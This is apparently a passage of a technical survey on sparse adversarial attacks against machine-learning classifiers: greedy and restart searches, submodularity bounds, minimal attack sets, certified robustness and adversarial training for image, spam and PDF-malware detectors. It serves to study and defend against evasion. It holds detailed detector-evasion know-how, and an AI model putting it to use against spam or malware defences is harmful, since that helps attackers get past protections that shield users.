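| Step | Gain from 1 | Gain from 2 | Gain from 3 | Gain from 4 | Choice | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 (tie) | 1 |
| 3 | – | 3 | 3 | – | 2 (tie) | 4 |

The attack {1, 2, 4} works but has one more feature than it needs. A deletion pass restores each flipped feature to its original value in turn, and flips it back only if the input no longer evades the classifier. Restoring feature 1 or feature 2 leaves only 1 point, so both stay flipped. Restoring feature 4 leaves 3 points, which is enough, so the pass ends with {1, 2}, one of the smallest attacks.

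Kantchelian and colleagues' version of greedy search also considers undoing earlier flips, which can trap it in a loop. If the 3 points required all of features 1, 2 and 3, the attacker would flip feature 4, then feature 1, find that no flip helps, and flip feature 1 back because it has the lowest number. The search would then flip feature 1 back and forth forever. The attacker can prevent this by not reconsidering changed features until the deletion pass.

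A deletion pass does not always recover the smallest attack. Suppose a classifier has five features and the attacker needs 3 points. Features 3, 4 and 5 add 1 point each, while features 1 and 2 add 3 points together but nothing separately. Greedy search picks 3, 4 and 5. Undoing any of them leaves 2 points, so the set is minimal and the deletion pass cannot improve it, although {1, 2} is smaller. The gap can be as large as we like. With 100 one-point features, a pair that adds 100 points only when both are flipped, and a threshold of 100, greedy search flips 100 features when two would be enough.

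The order of deletions also affects which subset the attacker finds. If the attacker starts with all five features flipped and tries to undo the flips one by one from 1 to 5, it ends with {3, 4, 5}. If it goes from 5 to 1, it ends with {1, 2}.

One pass may not even reach a minimal set. Suppose an input evades a classifier if feature 3 is on and either feature 1 is on or feature 2 is off. Starting from {1, 2, 3}, the attacker cannot undo feature 1, because {2, 3} fails. Undoing feature 2 works, but undoing feature 3 doesn't, so the pass ends with {1, 3}. Feature 1 is no longer needed once feature 2 is off, so the attacker has to repeat the pass until it removes nothing.

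### Finding the best change in a tree ensemble

Each greedy step can be slow when the classifier has many trees. A model with 1,000 trees of depth four has up to 15,000 thresholds, and each adds a range of values to try. Running all the trees on 15,000 candidates takes 60 million threshold tests for a single step.

Kantchelian and colleagues avoid most of this work with a method they call symbolic prediction, which sends all the candidates down each tree together:

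1. At every test, follow both branches and note which feature would have to change to take each one.
2. Abandon a path as soon as it would require changing two features.
3. At each leaf, record the changed feature, the range of values it needs, and how much the tree's output would change.
4. Add up these differences over all the trees and pick the feature and range with the largest total.

Suppose the attacker in the four-feature example has flipped features 4 and 1. In tree A, the "yes" branch for feature 1 now needs no change. Below it, turning on feature 2 leads to a leaf worth 3 points, and so does leaving feature 2 off and turning on feature 3. The "no" branch requires undoing feature 1, after which the method can follow only the path where feature 2 stays off. The method thus finds the gains for all three features in a single visit to the tree.

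For a model of total size m with T trees, symbolic prediction takes time proportional to m log m, compared with mT log(m/T) for brute force. Both times are polynomial and the saving is at most about a factor of T, although Kantchelian and colleagues describe the improvement as exponential. For the model with 1,000 trees, the formulas give a ratio of about 280 if we ignore constant factors. This saving made greedy search fast enough to supply the starting attack for their solver on the hardened model.

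### Changing pixels in pairs

For neural networks, an attacker can use derivatives instead of trying every change. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, look for pixels whose change raises the network's output for the attacker's target label and lowers the sum of its outputs for the other labels. They change the best pixels, recompute the derivatives and repeat.

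Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the method chooses pixels in pairs. In one example, a pixel has a derivative of 5 for the wanted label and 0.1 for the others, so it fails the second condition. Another has −0.5 and −6, so it fails the first. Their derivatives add up to 4.5 and −5.9, which meets both conditions. On images of handwritten digits, the attack produced the chosen wrong label 97.1 percent of the time and changed about 4 percent of the pixels on average (roughly 32 of 784). Each attack took less than a second.

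Adding two derivatives still does not reveal an interaction between two features, such as 1 and 2 in the four-feature example. To find it, the attacker would have to run the classifier with both features changed. Testing all six pairs finds {1, 2}, but an image with 784 pixels has about 307,000 pairs and 80 million triples. Searching pairs or triples would also fail if the classifier requires four simultaneous changes.

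### Coordinate greedy with random restarts

Restarting from random inputs is another way to escape a poor start. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) describes an attacker who minimizes the sum of the classifier's score and a penalty for changing the input. Coordinate greedy search picks a feature at random, tries all its values, and keeps the one that gives the lowest sum, repeating until the sum stops improving. The attacker runs this search from several random inputs and keeps the best result, or the original input if no result evades the classifier.

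Suppose each flip in the four-feature example costs 1.2 points. The best attacks are then the three pairs, since feature 4 costs more than it earns. From 0000, no single flip is worthwhile, so the search never moves. From a random start, the outcome depends on how many of the first three features are already on:

| Features 1 to 3 on at the start | Share of starts | Chance of reaching a best attack |
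|---|---|---|
| none | 1/8 | 0 |
| one | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| two | 3/8 | 1 |
| three | 1/8 | 1 |

With one feature on, the search succeeds if it considers one of the other two first. If it considers the feature that is on first, it turns that feature off to save 1.2 points and gets stuck. Overall, a run succeeds three times in four, so five independent runs all miss the optimum about 0.1 percent of the time.

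Li and Vorobeychik measured the same probability, that the best of L runs is not optimal, for real classifiers. It fell very quickly as L grew, and relatively few restarts were enough. Li and colleagues report the same pattern for a range of learning methods and for binary and continuous features.

Li and Vorobeychik also acknowledge that random restarts can be exponentially slow in general. Suppose an attack earns a large reward only if 30 features all change together, and each flip has a cost. A random start has all 30 on with probability 1/2³⁰. With 29 on, the search has to pick the missing one before any of the others, which happens one time in 30. With fewer on, it always fails. Only about one run in 540 million therefore succeeds, so the rapid convergence in their experiments is due to the classifiers they tested, not the method itself.

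### Diminishing returns and the 63 percent guarantee

Greedy search has a guarantee that needs no restarts if the attacker's gain is submodular, so that returns diminish, and monotone, meaning that an extra change never reduces it. If F(S) is the gain from changing the features in S, submodularity requires that for every set A contained in a set B, and every feature j outside B,

F(A ∪ {j}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {j}) − F(B).

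Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that k greedy steps then achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible gain from k changes. Let D be the gap between the current gain and the best gain. Making all k changes of the best attack would close the gap. Because returns diminish, their separate gains add up to at least D, so at least one of them gains D/k or more. The greedy step gains at least as much, so it leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap remains, which is below 1/e.

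A failed greedy search can then prove that no attack exists within the budget. For example, if the attacker needs 10 points and greedy search reaches only 6 within the budget, the best attack reaches at most 6/0.632, or about 9.5 points.

Lists of spam rules without negation have this property when the score is the number of matching rules. Deleting a word breaks every matching rule that contains it, and earlier deletions can only leave fewer rules to break. If k deletions are enough to break all m rules, then by the same calculation greedy search needs at most k ln m deletions, rounded up. For 1,000 rules and k = 10, the limit is 70 deletions. If every rule has two words, the rounding method for the CNF relaxation needs at most 20.

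The objective in the four-feature example is not submodular, and the 63 percent guarantee fails there. With a budget of two, greedy search scores 1 point out of a possible 3.

### Submodularity in real classifiers

For neural networks, proofs of submodularity depend on strong assumptions. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* proves it for simplified versions of some common text classifiers. One favourable case is a unit that outputs the largest of the values computed from separate parts of a text. Once changing one word has produced a high value, a second change elsewhere increases the output only by the amount its value exceeds the first. But if the two words are in the same phrase, the network may respond only when both change, as tree A does.

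Image classifiers need not be submodular even in very simple cases. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, give an example with a linear classifier and two features. The attacker tries to increase the logarithmic loss, a standard measure of how wrong a prediction is. Changing the second feature raises the loss by 0.57 if the first is unchanged and by 1.43 if it has already changed. The classifier's score is additive, so changing the second feature shifts the score by the same amount in both cases, and the violation of submodularity comes entirely from the curvature of the loss.

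Moon and colleagues nevertheless use algorithms designed for submodular functions. Their attacker sees the loss but not the network's weights. It raises or lowers every pixel value by a fixed small amount, and S is the set of values it raises. Choosing S is the same kind of problem as choosing an adversarial subset, although the attack is not sparse. Their local search adds values to S while this increases the loss, then removes values while that increases it further. It starts with large blocks of pixels and splits them into smaller ones.

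To save queries, the search stores each block's last measured gain and rechecks only the block with the highest stored gain. If returns diminish, a stored gain is never lower than the current one, so skipping the other blocks doesn't change the result. Otherwise, the search can miss attacks. In the four-feature example, it would flip feature 4, recheck one of the others, find a gain of zero and stop.

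The table compares the local search with Bandits and NES, two earlier attacks that estimate gradients from queries, and with projected gradient descent (PGD), which uses the network's gradients directly. It shows the success rate, with the average number of queries in brackets for the attacks that use only the loss.

| Test | Local search | Bandits | NES | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, network trained to resist attacks | 48.0% (1,261) | 38.6% (1,877) | 29.5% (2,872) | 47.2% |
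| Larger photographs, any wrong label | 98.5% (722) | 94.9% (1,030) | 80.3% (1,660) | 99.9% |
| Larger photographs, a chosen wrong label | 99.9% (7,485) | 92.3% (26,421) | 99.7% (16,284) | 100% |

On 100 CIFAR-10 images, the local search also reached slightly higher losses than PGD, and plain greedy insertion reached similar losses. These results suggest that violations of submodularity did little harm, but they don't measure the violations, and PGD's result is not the true optimum.

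The theoretical guarantees are weak here. For a nonnegative submodular function, the better of S and its complement achieves at least a third of the maximum value. Moon and colleagues extend this bound to approximately submodular functions by subtracting a penalty, equal to the worst violation for any pair of features times a count of pairs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If S and the best set each contain half of them and share half of those, the multiplier is about 2.4 million, so even a violation of one millionth could make the guarantee useless.

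Later attacks use a similar search when the attacker sees only the predicted label. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several attacks that reverse the direction of change for blocks of pixels, keep a reversal if a smaller change is then enough to alter the label, and move on to finer blocks.

### Minimal attack sets from a robustness checker

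Greedy search tests one altered input at a time. A robustness checker determines whether any permitted change to a chosen set of features can alter the label while all other features stay fixed. The attacker can use the results to find a minimal attack set, and the checker proves that no smaller part of the set would work.

The broader question also removes the need for repeated deletion passes. The attacker may leave some features in the set unchanged, so enlarging the set never loses an attack. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* points out that this monotonicity makes efficient searches with a checker possible. In the earlier example with features 1, 2 and 3, the checker finds that {2, 3} contains an attack, because flipping feature 3 alone works. A single pass can therefore drop feature 1, then feature 2, and end with {3}.

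The simplest search makes one call per feature. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) also uses binary search. The method orders the features and finds the shortest prefix that contains an attack. The last feature in that prefix must belong to the attack set, so the method keeps it free to change, discards every feature after it, and repeats the search on the features before it.

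With the five-feature classifier, the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 gives {1, 2} and the reverse order gives {3, 4, 5}. The checker therefore guarantees a minimal set but not a smallest one. Izza and Marques-Silva recommend finding a smallest set by giving the whole problem to a MaxSAT solver, if the classifier can be written in logic.

Binary search takes about log₂ n calls for each feature it keeps. With 784 pixels and an attack set of 10, that is about 100 calls instead of 784. But for one digit network, the sets averaged 186 pixels and the search made 1,235 calls, more than one per pixel.

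Their faster method, SwiftCXp, runs many calls in parallel. It divides the list at several points and checks all the resulting stretches at once. Late in the search, it also tests a group of features by holding each one fixed on its own. If each fix eliminates every attack, all the features are necessary and the method keeps the whole group. If several features are unnecessary, it can drop only one, because fixing one can make the others necessary. In the four-feature example, when features 1, 2 and 3 may change, an attack is still possible with any one of them fixed, but not with two.

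Izza and Marques-Silva tested networks that recognize handwritten digits or traffic signs, with a limit of four hours per image. SwiftCXp finished every test, but the binary-search times cover only the runs that finished.

| Network | Average pixels in the set | Binary search: finished (average time) | SwiftCXp: average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small fully connected | 66 | 65% (75 s) | 91 s |
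| Digits, fully connected | 186 | 80% (611 s) | 588 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 572 | 0% | 933 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 216 | 0% | 68 s |
| Traffic signs, small convolutional | 130 | 0% | 18 s |

Some of the improvement comes from hardware, since SwiftCXp ran 30 checkers at once and binary search ran one. The sets are large partly because each pixel could change only slightly, by at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the convolutional digit network. An attacker who can turn a black pixel white may need to change far fewer pixels.

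Exact checkers are still too slow for many larger networks, so *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses approximate bounds to find large groups of pixels that contain no attack. The method is designed to find sufficient reasons, the sets of features whose current values guarantee the label, but the same calculation rules out adversarial subsets. For each wrong label, it computes a linear upper limit on how far that label's score can rise above the correct label's. Each pixel that may change adds a fixed amount to this limit. If the total is at or below zero for every wrong label, no combination of changes to those pixels can change the classification.

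Suppose there is one wrong label, the limit starts at −5, and five pixels would add 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first three bring the limit to −1, so they contain no attack. Adding the fourth would bring it to 2, and the certificate would fail. With one wrong label, adding pixels in order from the smallest contribution gives the largest certified group. With several wrong labels, choosing the group becomes a knapsack problem with one constraint per label.

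Boumazouza and colleagues applied this method to a ResNet, a deep convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, where exact methods were impractical. On medium and large networks, it consistently found smaller sufficient reasons in less time than VERIX+, the leading earlier method. Because the bounds are loose, the method can fail to certify a group even when no attack on it exists. A second stage therefore searches for an attack through each uncertified pixel and can use VERIX+ to resolve the remaining cases.

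## Using approximate attacks to test and train classifiers

A successful approximate attack proves that a classifier is vulnerable, even if a smaller attack exists. Testing and training require a more reliable search, because their results also depend on the inputs for which the search finds no attack.

### Upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy

A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly both before and after any change within the attacker's budget. An approximate attack gives an upper bound on this share because each success rules out one input, but the search may miss adversarial subsets for the remaining inputs. A lower bound requires certificates, which prove that no attack within the budget works on a particular input.

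Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly. An attack that changes at most five pixels fools it on 25 of these, and a certification method proves that no such change can fool it on 40 others. Robust accuracy on the 100 images is therefore between 40 and 65 percent, with 25 correctly labeled images still unresolved. If a second attack succeeds on ten of them, the upper bound falls to 55 percent.

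A weak attack can also make the less robust of two classifiers look better. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) compares networks trained to resist attacks on a few pixels. The table shows the percent accuracy of two of these networks on CIFAR-100, a data set of small photographs, when the attacker can change ten pixels. For sPGD, it shows the better of two versions.

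| Attack | sAT (4 h 27 min of training) | Fast-LS-ℓ0 (1 h 5 min) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 65.3 |
| SAIF | 60.9 | 60.4 |
| sPGD | 56.8 | 54.4 |
| Sparse-RS | 41.6 | 54.3 |
| sAA | 41.6 | 52.2 |

sAT looks slightly more robust than Fast-LS-ℓ0 under the gradient attacks SAIF and sPGD, but almost 13 points less robust under Sparse-RS. Even the last row doesn't prove that Fast-LS-ℓ0 is better, because both of its figures are upper bounds. A proof would require certificates for more than 41.6 percent of the test images. An attack compares two classifiers fairly only if it comes about equally close to the optimum on both, which one can check with an exact MILP when the models are small enough.

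### Certifying a trained network

Many certification methods use a linear lower bound on the network's margin, which is the correct label's score minus a wrong label's score. If the bound's lowest value over all permitted inputs is above zero, the attacker cannot make the network choose that wrong label.

If the attacker can change every pixel slightly, the permitted images form a small box. But if the attacker can change any t pixels completely, the smallest box that contains all the permitted images is the set of all possible images, and no useful classifier gives all of those the same label.

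Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, avoid the box. Because the bounding function is linear, the sorting rule finds its exact minimum by taking its value at the original image and subtracting the t largest decreases that single pixels can cause. In their example, a function starts at 3.95, and three inputs can lower it by 1.4, 3 and 11.55. With a budget of two changed inputs, the minimum is −10.6, while the box allows all three changes and gives −12. Using the tighter bounds throughout the small example network raises the lower bound on its output from −1 to 0.05, which is enough to certify robustness.

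They also prove that the convex hull of the permitted images gives the same minimum as the images themselves. The remaining error therefore comes from the linear approximations of the network's units, and it can be very large. The next table covers the first 100 test images for several networks, with an attacker who can change one pixel. An exact verifier determined how many images were truly robust.

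| Network | Correctly labelled | Truly robust | Certified by linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 99 | 97 | 94 |
| Digits, small convolutional | 98 | 95 | 36 |
| Digits, large convolutional | 97 | 94 | 0 |
| Clothing, medium convolutional | 86 | 83 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 70 | 61 | 0 |

For the small convolutional digit network, the linear bounds prove only that robust accuracy is at least 36 percent. Even an attack that never succeeded would give an upper bound of 98 percent, which is much closer to the true value of 95 percent.

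CoVerD, an exact verifier for L0 attacks, gets better results by checking groups of pixels. Suppose an image has six pixels and the attacker can change two. There are 15 possible pairs, but each one is contained in at least one of the groups {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 5, 6} and {3, 4, 5, 6}, so certifying these three groups is enough. If CoVerD cannot certify a group, it divides it into smaller ones.

The original version of CoVerD certifies a group of pixels only if changing all of them would be safe. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's bound allows for only t changes within the group, so CoVerD can certify larger groups and needs fewer checks. This made it 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest robustness benchmarks. Exact certification still takes a lot of computation, and they allowed up to five hours per image on eight graphics processors.

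### Certificates from a vote

Certificates are much easier to compute if the defender designs the classifier to be certified. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2024) propose feature partition aggregation (FPA) in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*. FPA divides the features into separate groups, trains one submodel on each group, and outputs the label with the most votes. A changed feature can affect only one submodel, and one changed vote narrows the gap between two labels by at most two. The winning label is therefore safe if the number of changed features is at most half its lead over the runner-up, or less than half if a tie would go to the runner-up.

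Suppose 70 of 115 submodels vote "cat" and 45 vote "dog". The gap is 25, so the certificate covers 12 pixels. In the worst case, changing 12 pixels leaves "cat" ahead by 58 to 57, and changing a thirteenth could reverse the result. Reversing it may take more than 13 changes, because changing a pixel won't always change a submodel's vote.

In the four-feature example, evading the classifier from 0000 requires flipping two of features 1, 2 and 3, so the label can be written as a majority vote among three submodels that each test one of these features. At 0000 the vote is 3 to 0, and the certificate guarantees that no single flip changes the label. This is consistent with the smallest attack, which needs two flips.

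With more than two labels, a run-off can give larger certificates than a simple vote. Suppose six submodels vote "cat", five vote "dog" and three vote "frog", and the other eight all rank "cat" second. In a simple vote, one submodel switching from "cat" to "dog" changes the result. In a run-off between the top two labels, the three "frog" votes go to "cat", which wins by 9 to 5, so no single changed pixel can alter the outcome.

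Hammoudeh and Lowd compared FPA with randomized ablation, which classifies up to 100,000 copies of an input, each showing a random subset of its features. Randomized ablation's certificates hold with high probability, while those from FPA are certain. The table gives the median number of changed features that each method could certify, with its accuracy on unchanged inputs in brackets. For the two tabular data sets, a prediction counts as correct if it is within 3°C of the true temperature or 15 percent of the true house price.

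| Data | FPA | Randomized ablation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 13 pixels (62.4%) | 10 pixels (64.7%) |
| Handwritten digits | 12 pixels (87.2%) | 10 pixels (93.1%) |
| Weather | 4 features (76.1%) | 1 feature (75.2%) |
| House prices | 3 features (65.5%) | 1 feature (67.2%) |

The median ranks misclassified inputs below all certified ones, so a median of 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 means that robust accuracy is at least 50 percent when the attacker can change 13 pixels. With 180 submodels, FPA certified 41.6 percent of the images against changes to any 24 pixels. It took about 7 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 5.4 seconds for randomized ablation. On the tabular data, FPA used boosted trees and randomized ablation used linear models, but FPA still did better when it also used linear submodels.

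The certificates even cover an attacker who changes the same features throughout the training data, such as someone who controls one sensor in a network. The drawback is that no submodel can use interactions between features in different groups. If a label depends only on whether two random binary features are equal, a submodel that receives just one of them can only guess. The choice of groups therefore affects accuracy. On CIFAR-10, spreading each submodel's pixels evenly across the image increased certified accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points over random groups.

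### Exact training against deleted features

A defender can also include the attacker in the training objective. Globerson and Roweis do this exactly for linear classifiers when the attacker can delete K features from each input. Let y be the correct label, 1 or −1, and let cⱼ = y·wⱼ·xⱼ be the contribution of feature j to the correct answer. The worst deletion removes the K largest contributions, so the loss for one input is

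max(0, 1 − (the sum of all cⱼ) + (the sum of the K largest cⱼ)).

This favours classifiers that spread their weight across features. Suppose three features are all 1 and y = 1. The weights (6, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2) both give a score of 6, but deleting the most damaging single feature lowers the first score to 0 and the second to 4.

The difficulty is that training minimizes the loss while the attacker maximizes it. Globerson and Roweis use duality to rewrite the attacker's part as a minimum:

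the sum of the K largest cⱼ = the minimum over z of K·z + the sum of max(0, cⱼ − z).

If the contributions are 5, 3 and 1 and K = 2, setting z = 3 gives 6 + 2 = 8, which equals 5 + 3. No other value of z gives less than 8. We can now optimize the weights and z together in a single convex quadratic program, which a standard solver can solve exactly.

They compared the method with an ordinary linear support vector machine on small training sets of 50 examples per handwritten digit and 50 emails for spam. As they deleted more pixels from the digits, the method's error rate rose more slowly than the support vector machine's. On one spam data set, the method did better even without deletions. They deleted features at random, so these tests don't measure accuracy under the worst-case attack the method trains for. They also chose K separately for each deletion level, and K = 25 worked best for telling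 4 from 7 with 50 pixels missing.

The program has a variable for every combination of example and feature, so in 2006 it could handle only about a thousand of each. *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* approximately solves a similar problem using linear programming and analyzes how tight the approximation is. Globerson and Roweis left nonlinear support vector machines as an open problem because deleting a feature changes the function these machines use to compare inputs.

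### Adversarial boosting

For nonlinear classifiers, defenders usually generate attacks and add them to the training data. Kantchelian and colleagues do this while building a boosted ensemble, which grows by one tree per round. Each round of what they call adversarial boosting has three steps:

1. A greedy search changes up to 28 pixels in each of the 11,876 training images to lower the current ensemble's score for the correct label as far as it can.
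2. The altered images join the originals, with their correct labels.
3. The next tree reduces the ensemble's error on the combined set.

The next round replaces the altered images with new ones. Over 1,000 rounds, the method generated more than 11 million altered images, but no tree trained on more than 24,000 images at once. Kantchelian and colleagues chose a budget of 28, the number of pixels on an image's diagonal, because so few changes cannot make a handwritten 2 look like a 6.

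The result was the hardened model from the integer-programming tests, which seemed more robust under the L0 distance but was less robust under the other three. This is probably because the greedy search concentrates on large changes to a few pixels, so training includes few examples of tiny changes spread over many. Kantchelian and colleagues also had to raise the maximum tree depth from four to six to keep the error rate acceptable, which may have contributed to the lower robustness.

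### Retraining until no new attack appears

Li and Vorobeychik keep the attacks instead of discarding them after each round. Their retraining loop trains a classifier, attacks every malicious example in the training data, adds any new altered examples, and trains again. It stops when the attack solver finds no new examples, which took 5 to 20 rounds in their experiments.

When the loop stops, the final training loss is an upper bound on the classifier's loss if an attacker altered every malicious training example. Suppose one malicious email contributes 0.1 to the training loss and two altered versions contribute 0.3 and 0.2, for a total of 0.6. Because the loop has stopped, the attacker's response to the final classifier is already among these versions, so its loss is at most 0.3, which is less than the 0.6 counted in training. Adding up the losses for all the emails gives the bound.

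The proof assumes the solver returns the change the real attacker would make. If the solver missed a third version with a loss of 0.9, the bound would be wrong. Finding an optimal attack is NP-hard in general, and even an exact solver may return a different attack from the real one when several are equally good.

The four-feature example shows how a weak solver can end training too early. Suppose 0000 is a malicious training example and the attacker can flip at most two features. Greedy search flips feature 4 and one other feature, finds no evasion and returns the original input. The training loop then stops without adding any examples, although three pairs of flips evade the classifier.

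Random restarts allow a weaker guarantee. Li and Vorobeychik prove that, with a chosen probability, the lowest achievable total of errors under the optimal attack plus the usual penalty on large weights is no more than the training loss plus an allowance for missed attacks. With 1,000 malicious emails and a one-in-1,000 chance of missing the best attack on each, the allowance is one error for the expected miss plus a few more as a safety margin. But the defender has to estimate the chance of a miss, and neither guarantee extends beyond the training data.

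Both guarantees also hold only if the loop keeps every attack it has found, so they don't apply to adversarial boosting. Li and Vorobeychik's exact alternative uses a MILP to train a linear classifier against its attackers. The MILP handled only dozens of features, while the retraining loop handled thousands and performed nearly as well.

### Feature-space attacks and real files

Even an exact solver may solve the wrong problem if its model of the attacker is unrealistic. Simulated feature changes may not correspond to any working file, while a real attacker may be able to make larger changes than the model allows. The model is therefore neither a relaxation nor a restriction of the real attack, and robustness to the modeled attack doesn't guarantee robustness in practice.

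*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* tests how much this matters for detectors of malicious PDF files. It retrains the detectors using Li and Vorobeychik's loop with simulated attacks on features, then evaluates them with an automated attack that edits real files and checks that they still work. It also tries forbidding the simulated attacks from changing conserved features, which an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the file's malicious function.

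The table gives the percentage of 100 malicious test files for which the real attack failed. The last column shows results for detectors retrained on the real attack itself.

| Detector | Original | Simulated attacks | Simulated, conserved features fixed | Real attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (file structure) | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost (file structure) | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate, numerical features (file content) | 2 | 100 | – | 96 |
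| PDFRate, binary features (file content) | 100 | 100 | 100 | not needed |

Simulated attacks were a good substitute for the real one when the detector used file content, but not when it used file structure. Holding a handful of conserved features fixed closed most or all of the gap between the simulated and real attacks. Only eight of SL2013's 6,087 features are conserved, and an ordinary statistical method that also selected eight features found only three of them.

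Training against a more limited attacker produced more robust detectors. A plausible explanation is that the unrestricted simulation changes features that every working malicious file must keep, and training on these impossible files makes those features look less reliable than they are. Limiting the attacker also reduced the harm that retraining did to performance on ordinary files, where it had made malware harder to detect without false alarms.

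Retraining on one real attack worked well against that attack but often failed against others. A second attack, which only adds features, evaded most of these detectors every time but never evaded the three detectors retrained with conserved features fixed. Another attack defeated a classifier that used only conserved features, but the corresponding retrained detector, which used all 135 features, still caught 98 percent of the files. These detection rates are all upper bounds, because the attacks on real files are also heuristic.

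### Merlin-Arthur classifiers

Li and Vorobeychik's guarantee depends on an optimal or nearly optimal attack solver. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, derive a different kind of guarantee by comparing a hostile search with a helpful one. A classifier, Arthur, receives only a small part of each input. One program, Merlin, selects features that lead Arthur to the correct label, while another, Morgana, selects features that lead to the wrong one. Arthur receives no information about which program made the selection and can answer "don't know". Neither program changes any feature values, so Morgana's attack resembles strategic withholding.

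The aim is to guarantee that Merlin's features really indicate the label. High accuracy is not enough, because Merlin and Arthur can develop a code during training. Suppose boats and islands both appear with sea and sky. Merlin could select the sea in every picture of a boat and the sky in every picture of an island, and Arthur would be right every time. Morgana could then fool Arthur by selecting the sky in a picture of a boat.

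Let εc be the share of inputs for which Arthur fails to give the correct label with Merlin's features, and εs the share for which Morgana gets a wrong label, each measured on the worse of two classes. The precision of a feature is the probability that another input containing it has the same label. If the classes are equally common, the average precision of Merlin's features is at least

1 − εc − r / (1 − εc + r), where r = κ·εs/α.

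Here α is Morgana's success rate relative to Merlin's, counting only inputs that contain a feature Merlin has used successfully for the label in question. Morgana therefore doesn't have to find every attack, and only needs a success rate comparable to Merlin's on these inputs. With εc = 0.05, εs = 0.01 and κ = 1, the guaranteed precision is 94 percent if α = 1, 85 percent if α = 0.1, and 44 percent if α = 0.01.

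The constant κ measures how much features are spread across many inputs in one class but concentrated in a few in the other. Suppose one class has six pictures with a different fruit in each, plus one picture with six different fish. The other class has six pictures with a different one of those fish in each, plus one with all six fruits. Each fruit and each fish appears once in each class, so none of them indicates the label. But if Arthur treats fruit as evidence for the first class and fish as evidence for the second, the rule fails on only two of the 14 pictures. Here κ = 6, which lowers the guaranteed precision to 36 percent, below the true value of 50 percent.

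A strong Morgana also makes it harder to hide the basis of a decision. Wäldchen and colleagues trained a classifier on census data to accept only men, and penalized Merlin for revealing a person's sex. Without training against Morgana, Merlin communicated sex indirectly by selecting education for men and working hours for women. When they trained Arthur to resist Morgana, Merlin revealed the person's sex despite a moderate penalty. A larger penalty stopped this, but accuracy fell to about 45 percent.

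The guarantee covers the quality of Merlin's features, not Arthur's robustness to a stronger search than Morgana's. It also depends on α and κ, and Wäldchen and colleagues cannot confirm that κ is small for a real data set. In their tests on pairs of handwritten digits, they assumed that neither constant weakened the bound much. The bound never exceeded the measured precision and was close to it when Merlin could show many pixels, but dropped sharply when he could show only a few.
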